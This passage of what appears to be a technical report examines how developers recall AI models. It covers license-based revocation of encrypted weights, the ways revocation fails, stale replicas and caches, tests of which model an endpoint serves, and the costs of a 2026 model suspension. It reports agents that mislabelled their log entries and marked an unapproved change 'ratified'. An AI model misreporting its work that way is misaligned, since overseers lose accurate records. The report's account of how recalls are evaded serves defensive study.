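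1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer.
2. The customer's machine starts a serving program, which the developer has approved, in protected mode. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, a number that would be different if anyone had altered a single character.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret that its manufacturer built in, and the machine returns the result. Engineers call this remote attestation. The random number prevents the customer from sending an old answer again.
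4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, looks for the fingerprint on its list of approved programs, and checks that the customer's license is still valid.
5. If everything is in order, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected program can open, together with a license that has an expiry time.
6. The program decrypts the weights into protected memory and begins to answer requests. Before the license expires, the machine repeats the attestation to get a new one. If it fails to get one in time, the program stops answering and erases both the key and the weights from memory.

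The developer revokes the license by marking it as invalid on the key server. This doesn't require access to the customer's machine, which is the method's main advantage when a customer has stopped cooperating.

A developer could use the same method with a partner cloud, though AWS mentions no such key in its description of the deployment accounts. The partner would probably object that it would have to run a program the developer had approved, and get new approval every time it changed the program to suit its chips or fix a bug. Anthropic could then stop new replicas on Bedrock by itself, which AWS might not want because it sells Bedrock as a service that it operates entirely on its own.

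### A 24-hour license

Suppose a clinic runs a model on its own server under a 24-hour license, which the server renews every six hours. At noon on Tuesday, the developer revokes the license. If the clinic is connected to the internet, its server requests a renewal by 6 p.m., and the key server can send back a stop command.

If someone at the clinic pulls out the network cable at noon, the server goes on using its last license. A license issued just before noon on Tuesday is good until just before noon on Wednesday, and one issued just after 6 a.m. runs out just after 6 a.m. The disconnected clinic can therefore serve the model for between 18 and 24 hours after revocation. With L for the length of the license and r for the time between renewals:

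longest service after revocation = L

shortest service after a lost connection = L − r

Renewing a license more often helps a legitimate user, because a newer license lasts through a longer outage. It doesn't shorten the maximum time a copy can run after revocation, and it lengthens the average. If the server renewed only at expiry, a disconnected clinic would have 12 hours left on average. With renewals every six hours, it has 21.

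The server can't distinguish a clinic that is evading a recall from one whose line is down, because no renewal arrives in either case. Suppose a storm cuts the connection at 6 p.m. on Friday and the phone company repairs it at 9 a.m. on Monday. The clinic's model stops between noon and 6 p.m. on Saturday and stays off for 39 to 45 hours. A 72-hour license would have lasted the weekend, but it would also have let a clinic that was evading a recall keep using the model for up to three days.

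| License length (L) | Time between renewals (r) | Shortest service after a lost connection | Longest service after revocation, if disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| 72 hours | 6 hours | 66 hours | 72 hours |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |

A site that never connects to the internet, such as a secret military network, needs someone to carry in each new license on a disk. Nobody will want to do that every day, so the licenses will probably last for weeks or months, and a revocation could take just as long to take effect.

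The developer's key server is a weak point too. If it fails for more than a day, every customer with a 24-hour license loses access to the model, even if no one intended a halt. This makes the server an obvious target for anyone who wants to cause an outage.

### Where revocation fails

The example assumes that the program enforces the expiry time while it runs. In a simpler design, the machine needs permission only when it loads the weights, so a replica that already has them in memory keeps running after revocation until it next restarts. If 2 percent of replicas restart each day because of faults and updates, about 13 percent will have stopped after a week, and more than half will still be running after a month.

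Operators also like to keep a local copy of the key so that they can restart replicas when the key server is down. This is harmless if the key stays in protected memory and expires with the license. But a copy on an ordinary disk permanently defeats the scheme. The developer can encrypt the next version with a new key, but the old key will still decrypt the file the customer already has.

Disconnected machines also need a trustworthy clock. If the program takes the time from the operating system, a dishonest customer can set the clock back every evening. The program can instead count the hours itself, but the count stops when the machine is off. The developer could fix this by requiring the machine to contact the key server after every restart, but then a short power cut during the storm would stop the clinic's model at once, with most of the license unused.

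Readable copies of the weights matter far more than encrypted backups, which are useless without the key. An operator may have more readable copies than it realizes. Operators convert weights to suit their chips or to load them faster, as Zhu and colleagues did when they arranged a model's weights as one continuous block, and the converted file is a complete copy under a different name. A program that crashes may write its memory to disk, including any weights it had loaded, and a fine-tuned version contains most of what its parent contained.

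None of this helps against a partner that already has readable weights and refuses to stop. The developer can go to court, withhold its next model or ask a government to step in, but all of these take time. A partner that accepted encryption from the start can't start new replicas after revocation. However, it owns the chips, and physical access gives it a better chance of extracting a chip's secret than a remote attacker would have. Amazon and Google seem unlikely to try this with a model they sell under contract, but a developer that ships encrypted weights to a customer in a hostile country should probably assume that someone will try to extract the secret.

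### What a proof of deletion can show

After a recall, the developer will want evidence that the holder has complied. The approved program can send a final signed message confirming that it has erased the weights from its memory, and an auditor can inspect the disks. A senior employee can also sign a certificate of destruction, which is not technical proof but raises the penalty for lying.

A developer can also test whether a particular disk still holds the weights. For an 8 TB disk, the developer sends the holder 8 TB of random data, waits, and then asks for a fingerprint of all of it, calculated with a number the developer has just chosen. Random data can't be compressed, so a holder that answers correctly must have kept all 8 TB, leaving no room on the disk for the weights. The test works only if the developer knows the disk's true capacity and can be sure that the answer didn't come from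 another machine.

Evidence that a particular machine no longer holds the weights doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so an inspector who finds a properly wiped disk can't tell whether someone copied its contents before the wipe. A holder can easily prove it has the weights by answering questions about randomly chosen parts of the file, but no equivalent test can prove it doesn't have them, because a holder hiding a copy can deliberately fail to answer. Querying the holder's public service may reveal that it still runs the model, but won't reveal an unused copy.

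If a decryption key has never left protected hardware, destroying it is better evidence that the weights can no longer be used than deleting a file is. Destroying the key disables every copy encrypted with it at once, including forgotten backups, so the developer only has to establish what happened to the key. If the weights have ever been outside protected memory in readable form, the developer again has to rely on the holder's word.

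### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't use any of these methods. The file is readable, anyone can run it with any program, and someone who finds an expiry check in the program can delete the check.

Microsoft researchers released a family of language models called WizardLM-2 on April 15, 2024, and took them down a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that the company required, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet.

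OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes how the company, which ran open models for paying customers, also put the largest version of WizardLM-2 online almost as fast as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the open model that Microsoft had fine-tuned, which came from the French company Mistral. Someone searching for hosts of WizardLM-2 by name could easily have missed it. Even if Microsoft had recovered every copy, Mistral's original would still have been available to anyone who wanted to repeat the fine-tuning.

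The user emsi still offers a copy of the model on Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer. The page, *WizardLM 2*, describes the copy as the original version. The download is compressed to about four bits per weight. A site that tried to block the model by comparing files with Microsoft's originals would not recognize this copy, because compression changes the whole file.

Microsoft tried another withdrawal in 2025. On August 25 it released VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. According to *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page, Microsoft removed the code eleven days later, after it found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe the misuse, but the page lists fake recordings for impersonation and fraud among the tool's risks.

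Microsoft only partly withdrew VibeVoice. Its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still includes the weights of the 1.5B version. The company removed a larger version, but another Hugging Face page, *vibevoice-models*, offers a copy that was made from yet another copy. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, copy and redistribute it, and the page's uploader maintains that the license still applies to the weights. That is the uploader's opinion, not a court ruling. However, the MIT license has no expiry date, and even a developer that had kept the right to end its license would still have to find the people using the model.

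Weights are no use without a program that runs them, so removing the code was reasonable to try, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have downloaded the code at the same time. Asking people to delete their copies would not help much even if nearly all of them complied. If 10,000 people have a file and 99 percent delete it, 100 copies are left, and one is enough to supply everyone again.

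A takedown can still reduce casual use. Fewer people will find a model after it disappears from the developer's page, and commercial hosts with a reputation to protect may drop it. The expensive hardware that large models need also limits use, though compression lowers the requirement. But a takedown doesn't recall existing copies, and it is least effective against people determined to misuse the model.

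### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of open publication can accept all of this and still see the lack of a recall as an advantage. Everyone who used Fable 5 lost it on one evening in June 2026, including Americans whom the government's order did not name. A hospital or university with its own copy of a published model can't lose it that way. It can keep the same weights for ten years, so researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, and it can process confidential records without sending them to anyone. AWS cites local data processing as an advantage for customers who run DeepSeek-R1 themselves.

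Outsiders can also examine a published model in ways that a developer's API doesn't allow. In one small example, OctoAI published toxicity test results for WizardLM-2, which Microsoft had released without running its own required test. If outsiders find a fault, users can repair their copies without waiting for the developer. But nobody can force them to, and the people a halt is meant to stop are the least likely to do so.

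Recalling a model achieves little if similar models are freely available. WizardLM-2, for example, was close to other open models of its day. Recall matters more the further a model is ahead of the alternatives, because people can't get its dangerous abilities elsewhere.

The argument for openness is therefore strongest when a bad release would do limited harm, or when the developer already knows a good deal about how people will use the model. A developer can learn this by offering the model through an API for some months before publishing the weights. Microsoft noticed the misuse of VibeVoice within eleven days, so even a short period of hosted service might have revealed it while the company could still switch the tool off. A delay can't reveal the misuse that would appear only once people could fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards.

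### Stolen weights

A stolen copy can be harder to deal with than a published one, because the developer may not know that it exists. An encrypted file is useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But if the thief copied readable weights from a machine's memory, revocation has no effect, because the thief will never run the approved program or request a license. The developer can't change stolen weights the way it could change a stolen password, so the model will keep working as well as it did when it was stolen.

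A thief who wants to keep a stolen model secret, or keep it from rivals, has good reason not to publish it, so there may be few copies and the police may be able to seize them. If the thief puts the file online, the police can no longer seize every copy.

Encryption and attestation are more useful before a theft than after one, because they reduce the number of places where readable weights exist. Each partner that holds a readable copy adds to that number, as does each region where the partner stores one. The developer can't inspect the partners' machines and may have to rely on them to notice a theft.

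## What keeps running after a withdrawal, and how to check

A withdrawn model or its output can remain in use even when every company that holds the weights cooperates. A server in one region may have missed the instruction and still be running the model. A reseller may still serve saved answers that the model wrote last week, and a script that the model wrote for a customer may still run every night. Unloading replicas would fix only the first problem, because the saved answers and the script no longer need the weights.

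### Replicas that still answer

Operators copy their routing tables to every region so that each region can work if the others fail. If an update misses one copy, that region keeps a stale route, a path to the withdrawn model that should have been closed. Gateways and resellers keep their own lists, which can go out of date in the same way. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a user's table of shutdown dates that lists January 16, 2026, for codex-mini-latest, with a note that the model was "still working" on January 20. This was a planned retirement, and OpenAI may have left the model on for a few extra days, but a customer who relied on the published date to conclude that the model was off would have been wrong.

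Reserved capacity is also easy to miss. Some customers rent replicas for their exclusive use, and their requests may bypass the shared load balancer. If the operator withdraws a model by changing only the shared routing, these replicas stay in service.

In a batch job, a customer uploads a file of perhaps thousands of requests, and the operator runs them when it has spare capacity. If the operator checks permissions only at upload, a job uploaded at noon can still start at midnight, even if the operator blocked the model at the entry point at 10 p.m. To prevent this, the operator has to cancel the queued jobs or recheck the list of blocked model names before running each request. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a batch interface and two other interfaces for GPT-5.6, so someone checking a withdrawal would have to cover all three.

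A block at the entry point ends an ordinary chat at the next message, but it may not end a voice conversation. The app can keep one connection open for the whole call, and the entry point may check the model's name only when that connection opens. If so, the operator has to close the open connections or wait for the callers to hang up.

Unloading the parent model stops some derivatives but not others, depending on how the customer made them. Full fine-tuning produces a complete new file of weights, which a replica can load without the parent. A cheaper method produces an adapter, a small set of numbers that the replica must combine with the parent's weights. Unloading the parent everywhere would therefore stop all its adapters. They would keep running if the operator only refused requests that name the parent.

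The forum table suggests that derivatives can outlast their parent model by about two years. It lists a shutdown date of September 13, 2024, for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and October 23, 2026, for versions that customers had fine-tuned from it. In a planned retirement, the extra time is a courtesy to customers who paid for fine-tuning, but it would be a serious gap in an emergency, because a fault from the parent's training may well be present in its derivatives.

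### Response caches and prompt caches

A cache stores earlier results so that a computer doesn't have to repeat work. Language model services use two kinds, which people often confuse. A response cache holds finished answers, while a prompt cache holds intermediate values the model computes as it reads a prompt.

A response cache can return an answer without running any model. If a shop's customers often ask how to return a purchase, for example, the reseller can store the model's answer and send the same text to the next person who asks. Some caches also match questions that are worded differently but mean the same, which engineers call semantic caching. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that the hosting company Fireworks AI disclosed its use of this method.

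After a withdrawal, old answers therefore keep appearing until their cache entries expire or someone deletes them. If the cache recorded which version produced each answer, the reseller can delete only the faulty version's answers; otherwise it has to empty the whole cache. Apps also keep answers outside anything usually called a cache, such as a product description saved in the shop's database.

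A prompt cache can't answer anything by itself. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model consults when it writes later tokens. In simplified form:

key = W_K × x

value = W_V × x

Here x is the layer's current representation of the token, and W_K and W_V are tables of numbers in the weights. If a thousand requests begin with the same long instructions, the operator can calculate the keys and values for those instructions once and reuse them.

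The cached keys and values fit only the weights that produced them. Another version of the model has different W_K and W_V, and x also differs in every layer after the first because the preceding layers have changed. If a replica loaded the earlier weights but kept the old cache, it would generate text with one version from a prompt processed by another. The two versions may be similar enough for the result to look like ordinary text, so an error message is unlikely. The operator has to empty the cache at each change of version, or label every entry so that only the matching weights use it. This matters most for the fast methods that replace weights in a running replica, because a full restart clears the accelerator's memory.

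An empty prompt cache also slows the service at first, because the replicas have to process all the shared instructions again. An operator that planned its spare capacity assuming a full cache may run short in the first minutes after a rollback.

### Conversations, saved memory and the work of agents

A conversation that began with the withdrawn model usually continues with its replacement. The app sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the replacement receives all of the withdrawn model's replies and may continue in the same way. In April 2025, for example, a user might have asked the sycophantic GPT-4o about quitting a job, received enthusiastic encouragement, and returned to the same chat after the rollback. The restored version would have received that encouragement as if it were its own earlier reply. An app can reduce this effect by starting a new conversation or marking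 the older replies as unreliable.

Saved memory lasts longer. Some assistants write notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If a faulty model noted that a user "prefers not to hear objections", that note will keep appearing in its successor's conversations for months. The developer can look for notes written while the faulty version was in service, but only if it recorded when each note was written and which version wrote it.

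Agents leave more behind, because they act on other systems. Suppose a company asks an agent for a daily sales report. The agent writes a script, schedules it for 2 a.m., and creates an account with a password so that the script can read the sales database. The script doesn't need the model once it is set up, so it will still run after a worldwide halt, and anyone who obtains the password can still use the account. An agent may also have started other agents that use a different company's model, and an order to halt the first model would not cover them.

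To clean up, the company needs a record of the files the agent changed, the accounts and keys it created, the jobs it scheduled and the machines it rented. Staff can then revoke the keys and review the scheduled jobs. Much of the agent's work may be sound and in daily use, which is a reason not to delete everything it touched, even though that would be simpler. If the agent had permission to act without leaving a record, staff have to search the systems it could reach.

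### Two customers in a rollback

Suppose a developer releases a July version of a model to replace its June version, and in August finds a serious fault in the July version. A travel company calls the model by an alias. A bank has tested the July version and calls it by its pinned name.

| Step | Travel company (alias) | Bank (pinned to July) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rollback | July version | July version |
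| The developer points the alias at June | June version | July version |
| The developer refuses requests for July | June version | Error |
| The bank edits its software | June version | June version |

The travel company gets the earlier version without doing anything, and may not notice unless its own software depends on the July version's behavior. The bank keeps running the faulty version even after the developer says it has rolled back. When the developer then blocks the July version, the bank's service fails until the bank changes the model name. If the bank had stayed on the June version, neither the fault nor the rollback would have affected it.

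Developers encourage customers to do as the bank did. Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended in 2025 that customers use specific versions in production. Anthropic's API offers newer Claude models only under pinned names, so the company has no alias to move, and a rollback would depend on its customers.

The wording of a model's name is also a poor guide to what will keep running. OpenAI's alias gpt-5.6 leads to gpt-5.6-sol, so if OpenAI pointed the alias elsewhere, customers who had written the longer name would stay on gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists August 10, 2026, as the shutdown date for both gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. A customer who chose a "latest" name hoping it would always work would have had to change it.

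For older Claude models, a customer can look up the full model name behind an alias with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. The result can confirm that Anthropic has changed its list of names, but not that every replica serving that name has loaded the right weights.

### An inventory and test calls

Checking a withdrawal starts with a list of everything that should have stopped. For each replica, the list needs to include the operator, the region, the weights file it loaded and every name that leads to it. Each derivative needs an entry showing its parent, because neither its name nor a file comparison would reliably reveal the connection.

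One model can have many names, so checking whether it is still running requires a list of them. Claude Haiku 3 was claude-3-haiku-20240307 on Anthropic's API, anthropic.claude-3-haiku-20240307-v1:0 on Bedrock and claude-3-haiku@20240307 on Google Cloud. The list also needs the deployment names that customers chose on Microsoft Foundry. It needs two sets of entries for AWS, because the Claude Platform on AWS uses Anthropic's names without Bedrock's prefix, according to AWS's *Available models*.

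The next step is to call every model name on every channel and in every region, including the batch interface and any reserved capacity. Few outside monitors test nearly this widely. While Fable 5 was suspended, AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* reported on calls made every five minutes, but only to Anthropic's API and to OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. A monitor like that could have missed a Bedrock region that was still serving the model.

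Gateways that reroute requests automatically complicate the test. *KBF* (2026), which describes a method for identifying models, fixed the provider and switched off fallback routing when collecting reference answers through OpenRouter. A tester checking a withdrawal needs the same settings, or an answer from one route could hide a refusal on another.

Cached responses can also mislead a tester. Willison (2026) tested Fable 5 with the word "hi", a message likely to be cached. His last two answers probably came from a replica, though, since their wording differed slightly. A safer test is to include a random phrase in each request and ask the model to use it in the reply.

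One refused call is weak evidence that a model has been withdrawn, because some of the replicas behind an endpoint, the address that software calls, may still be serving it. If a share p of requests still reaches the withdrawn model, n calls will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of reaching it at least once, a tester needs 29 calls if p is 10 percent, 299 if p is 1 percent, and 2,995 if p is 0.1 percent. The formula assumes that the load balancer chooses a replica afresh for each call. With sticky routing, calls from one account may all go to the same replica, so the tester should spread them over many accounts.

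### Gao's test of which model an endpoint serves

An answer returned under a withdrawn model's name doesn't prove that the model wrote it. The operator may have sent the request to a fallback model, or a reseller may be selling a different model under a well-known name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that don't disclose where their answers come from. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed a test that compares answers with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues caution that a pass proves little about later requests, because a reseller can change its supplier at any time.

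Asking the model for its name doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but rarely their size. Other models often claimed to be Llama, Meta's openly published model, when a system prompt told them they were.

Gao and her co-authors at Stanford treated the question as a statistical one. They wanted to know whether companies that host Llama serve the same weights that Meta released. A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so they compared two collections of answers rather than two single ones. The test works as follows:

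1. The tester chooses 25 prompts. Each asks the model to continue a 100-character passage from Wikipedia, in one of five languages.
2. The tester collects about 10 continuations per prompt from the endpoint and the same number from a trusted copy of the model, which makes 250 from each source. Each is at most 50 tokens long.
3. For every pair of continuations of the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token.
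4. The tester averages these counts within each collection and between the two, and calculates a distance:

distance = average within the reference + average within the endpoint − 2 × average between them

5. To learn how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester draws two collections from the trusted copy and calculates their distance, 1,000 times over. If the endpoint's distance is larger than 95 percent of these, the tester concludes that the endpoint serves something different.

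Suppose, for example, that the trusted copy returns "the bank opened" and "the bank closed", while the endpoint returns "a bank opened" and "a bank failed". Within each collection, the two answers match at two positions. The four pairs between the collections match at 2, 1, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1.25. The distance is therefore 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.25) = 1.5. If both collections came from the same model, answers would match about as well between collections as within them, and the distance would be close to zero.

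Gao and colleagues first tried the test on five models they had altered themselves, by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The median detection rate was 77.4 percent, with false alarms held to 5 percent. The test was much weaker at detecting weights stored as 16-bit numbers, which produce nearly the same answers as full-precision weights. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time.

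They then compared 13 different models with each other, counting matching characters instead of tokens because the models split text into tokens differently. The test detected every swap except those between some pairs of Llama models. It distinguished Llama 3 8B from its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, in 76 percent of trials. A rollback also replaces a model with a close relative, so the 76 percent figure is probably a better guide to how well the test would detect one than the perfect scores are.

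In the summer of 2024, three researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies and found that 11 served something different from Meta's weights. They used a stricter standard here than in the rest of their paper, holding false alarms to 1 percent and counting an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, a changed setting or another model. Some differences were large, with Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

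To use the test after a withdrawal, an outsider needs reference answers saved while the model was still available, because nobody outside can run a closed model's weights. After a rollback, the tester can compare the endpoint's answers with saved answers from both the faulty version and the earlier one. The best result is a clear difference from the faulty version and no difference from the earlier one. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a test with a 77 percent detection rate misses almost a quarter of real differences.

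### Later tests and their limits

Gao's test works poorly when an endpoint mixes two models, as it would if a few replicas were stale. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test detected it no more often than it raised false alarms. They also compared answers word for word, with each model set to always choose its most probable token. Across 100 prompts, the commercial services' answers never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers' own machines, because differences in hardware and software changed the text.

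Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm designed *API-TAIL* (2026) for such mixtures. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider may use unusual settings, but these tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then flags the endpoint if too many individual answers remain very surprising.

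When 10 percent of 200 requests went to another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It raised false alarms on at most 6.9 percent of audits at each of 26 ordinary commercial endpoints. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of Gao's test detected no substitutions. Researchers with a rival method ran that comparison, and they set both tests' thresholds high enough to tolerate many legitimate settings.

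The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which is what an operator restores in a rollback. When Qwen3.6-27B answered 10 percent of requests in place of Qwen3.8-27B, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69 percent, depending on the type of request and who hosted the older model. In the worst setup, the rate never exceeded 7 percent, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude, but Anthropic could use it to check what Bedrock is serving without access to AWS's machines.

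*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to detect a changed model, using prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally probable. Even when the model is set to choose the most probable token, its answer to such a prompt can vary from one call to the next. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later needs only three new answers to each to check for a change.

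On models that the researchers had altered slightly, this test scored 0.9 and Gao's test, at the same cost, scored 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them. The company had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

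The test detects a change but doesn't identify the new model, so an endpoint that changed might be serving the right version or any other. In a withdrawal, the test is therefore most useful for finding endpoints that should have changed but haven't. It needs answers from before the change, and the researchers found suitable prompts on only 78 percent of the 131 endpoints they searched.

Token probabilities provide a stronger signal when an operator reveals them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), earlier work from the same group, used them to detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them. According to Cai, neither Anthropic nor Bedrock did in March 2025, so a test of Claude on those channels would have had to rely on the output text.

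### Comparing logs

None of these experiments covered a substitute that answered fewer than 5 percent of requests. One stale replica in a fleet of a thousand would answer about 0.1 percent, and the operator's logs are a better place to look for it. The operator can search them for any request answered after the cutoff by a replica that had loaded the withdrawn weights file, rather than searching by the model's public name. With the inventory's record of each model's parents, the search will also find derivatives.

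Comparing the operator's log with a customer's can show why a withdrawn model still seems to be answering. The error that ended Willison's test included a request number, which both sides can use to find the request in their logs. If a reseller's log shows an answer at 11 p.m. and the operator has no matching request, the answer probably came from a response cache or another route. If the operator's log shows an answer at 11 p.m. to a request made at noon, a batch job was probably still running.

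If a partner or customer runs the replicas, the developer has to ask them to search their logs. A dishonest operator could leave entries out, so test calls from outside are still a useful check.

### Forty endpoints

Suppose a developer has checked 40 endpoints and is 99 percent sure that each one is off. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 40 are off is:

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

The chance that at least one endpoint is still on is therefore about one in three. To be 95 percent sure that all of them are off, the developer would need to be about 99.87 percent sure of each one.

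Independence is a doubtful assumption because endpoints share causes of failure. Suppose each of four cloud companies runs ten of the endpoints from one central list of blocked names, so that all ten stop or stay on together depending on whether the company updates its list. The probability that everything is off is then 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. But each failure now leaves ten endpoints running instead of one, so the average number still on is 0.4, the same as under independence. However the failures are related, the probability that all 40 are off must lie between 0.60 and 0.99.

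The checks can share an error too. If the tester misspells the model's name in the script, all 40 endpoints will return "not found", as they would after a successful withdrawal. Running the script before the halt, when every call should succeed, would expose the mistake. It would not reveal an endpoint missing from the inventory, such as one serving a fine-tuned version that a customer has deployed under a different name.

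## What a halt costs, and when it is worth the cost

The more completely an operator halts a model, the more people lose a service they were using. The losses of June 2026 are the best available guide to how much harm a halt does, though they probably understate it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies depended on it, and Anthropic kept its other models running.

### Who bears the cost

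When Fable 5 became unavailable on June 12, Gene Kim, who writes books about running software reliably, was using several long-lived agents to run his personal archive, a system of about 50 code repositories. O'Reilly Radar's *Stranded in the Slow Zone* reports that the two agents he relied on for judgment switched to Opus 4.8 in mid-conversation. Kim stopped a dozen timers and the main schedule, but one scheduled job still ran at 3 a.m.

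Few of the failures produced an error message. One agent signed its log entries as Fable all day, although Opus was doing the work. A change went into the main copy of the code labeled "ratified" although nobody had ratified it, and the dashboard showed no problem. Kim recovered in a few hours only because Fable had left documentation drafts, about 80 percent finished, that two new Opus sessions could follow. This was one man's hobby project, but it suggests that a silent switch to a weaker model can do more damage than a refusal, which would have stopped his agents.

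National Law Review pointed out that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products could lose service even if all their staff were American. One customer, Legion, went to court. Its federal complaint alleges immediate, irreparable and existential harm, according to Weiss Ratings' investor newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. No court had ruled on that claim when the newsletter appeared.

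Security teams lost Mythos 5, which many were using to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organizations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In the same article, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized a letter of protest that nearly 150 security leaders signed. The signatories knew the field, but many also wanted to regain access to the model themselves. None of this establishes that an attacker broke into a system because its defenders had lost the model.

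A halt would do the most harm in services where an interruption is itself dangerous. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes another MP, Alistair Carns, who wrote that British hospitals were piloting the model. In these reports, neither man names a hospital or describes harm to a patient. A hospital testing a three-day-old model presumably still has its old way of working, but after two years it might not. O'Brien and colleagues had that kind of dependence in mind when they warned that a shutdown could lead to deaths.

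Anthropic bore some of the cost too. It reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between June 9 and June 14 (Tech Jack Solutions, *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20*, 2026). The analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the company was hurting itself most by fighting the government, but this was his opinion about its future value, not a measured loss. Customers losing the habit of using its products may matter more in the long run. Kim had used only Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because he expected switching to be hard. He has since tried OpenAI's Codex, found that his prompts carried over with almost no effort, and now uses it more than half the time.

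### Where the requests go

When a model becomes unavailable, most of its users still have work to do, so while some give up or go to a competitor, the others send their requests to a fallback model. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese analysis of Opus 4.8's quality after the suspension, cites documentation saying that Claude Code can switch to another model when the chosen one is overloaded, unavailable or returning an error that a retry won't fix. That probably explains why Kim's agents moved to Opus without his help, while Willison's script, which called the API directly, only got errors.

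The fallback model's fleet may be too small for the extra work. For example, suppose a fleet can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If the withdrawn model's users add 400, 100 requests fail in the first second. If software resends each failed request immediately, as it often does, 1,200 arrive in the next second and 200 fail. By the tenth second, half of all requests fail, although new requests exceed capacity by only 10 percent.

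Customers' software can prevent this spiral by waiting a little longer before each retry and adding a random delay. The operator can withdraw the model from one group of accounts at a time so that the load on the fallback model rises in steps. It can also run the fallback model on the accelerators freed by the withdrawn model, but a very large model takes several minutes to start, and the surge comes in the first few minutes.

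Opus 4.8 may have had this problem on June 12, but Anthropic's status notices give no cause for the errors that night. The company reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. Eastern Time, 73 minutes after announcing the suspension of Fable 5, and marked them as resolved at 10:11, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists the length as 12 minutes, but its own timestamps are eight minutes apart.

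The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Opus 4.8 often had similar trouble, and IsDown (2026) lists six incidents that name it between May 29 and June 8, before the suspension. Anthropic also posts its notices after the errors begin. The delay was 25 minutes on June 6 (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026), 14 minutes on June 8 (Anthropic's record for that incident), and nine minutes on June 17 (Anthropic, *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026). If the delay on June 12 was similar, the errors began between about 9:38 and 9:54 p.m., before Willison lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59.

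Other customers may have lost Fable 5 earlier, so a surge is still possible. The cause could also be a side effect of the change that blocked Fable 5, or the timing could be a coincidence. Opus 4.8 had two more incidents on June 17, according to Anthropic's second and third records of that day. On June 23 several Claude models had elevated errors, and The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) found no published analysis of the cause. Until Anthropic explains these incidents, they can't be counted among the costs of the halt.

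### Users who want the old model back

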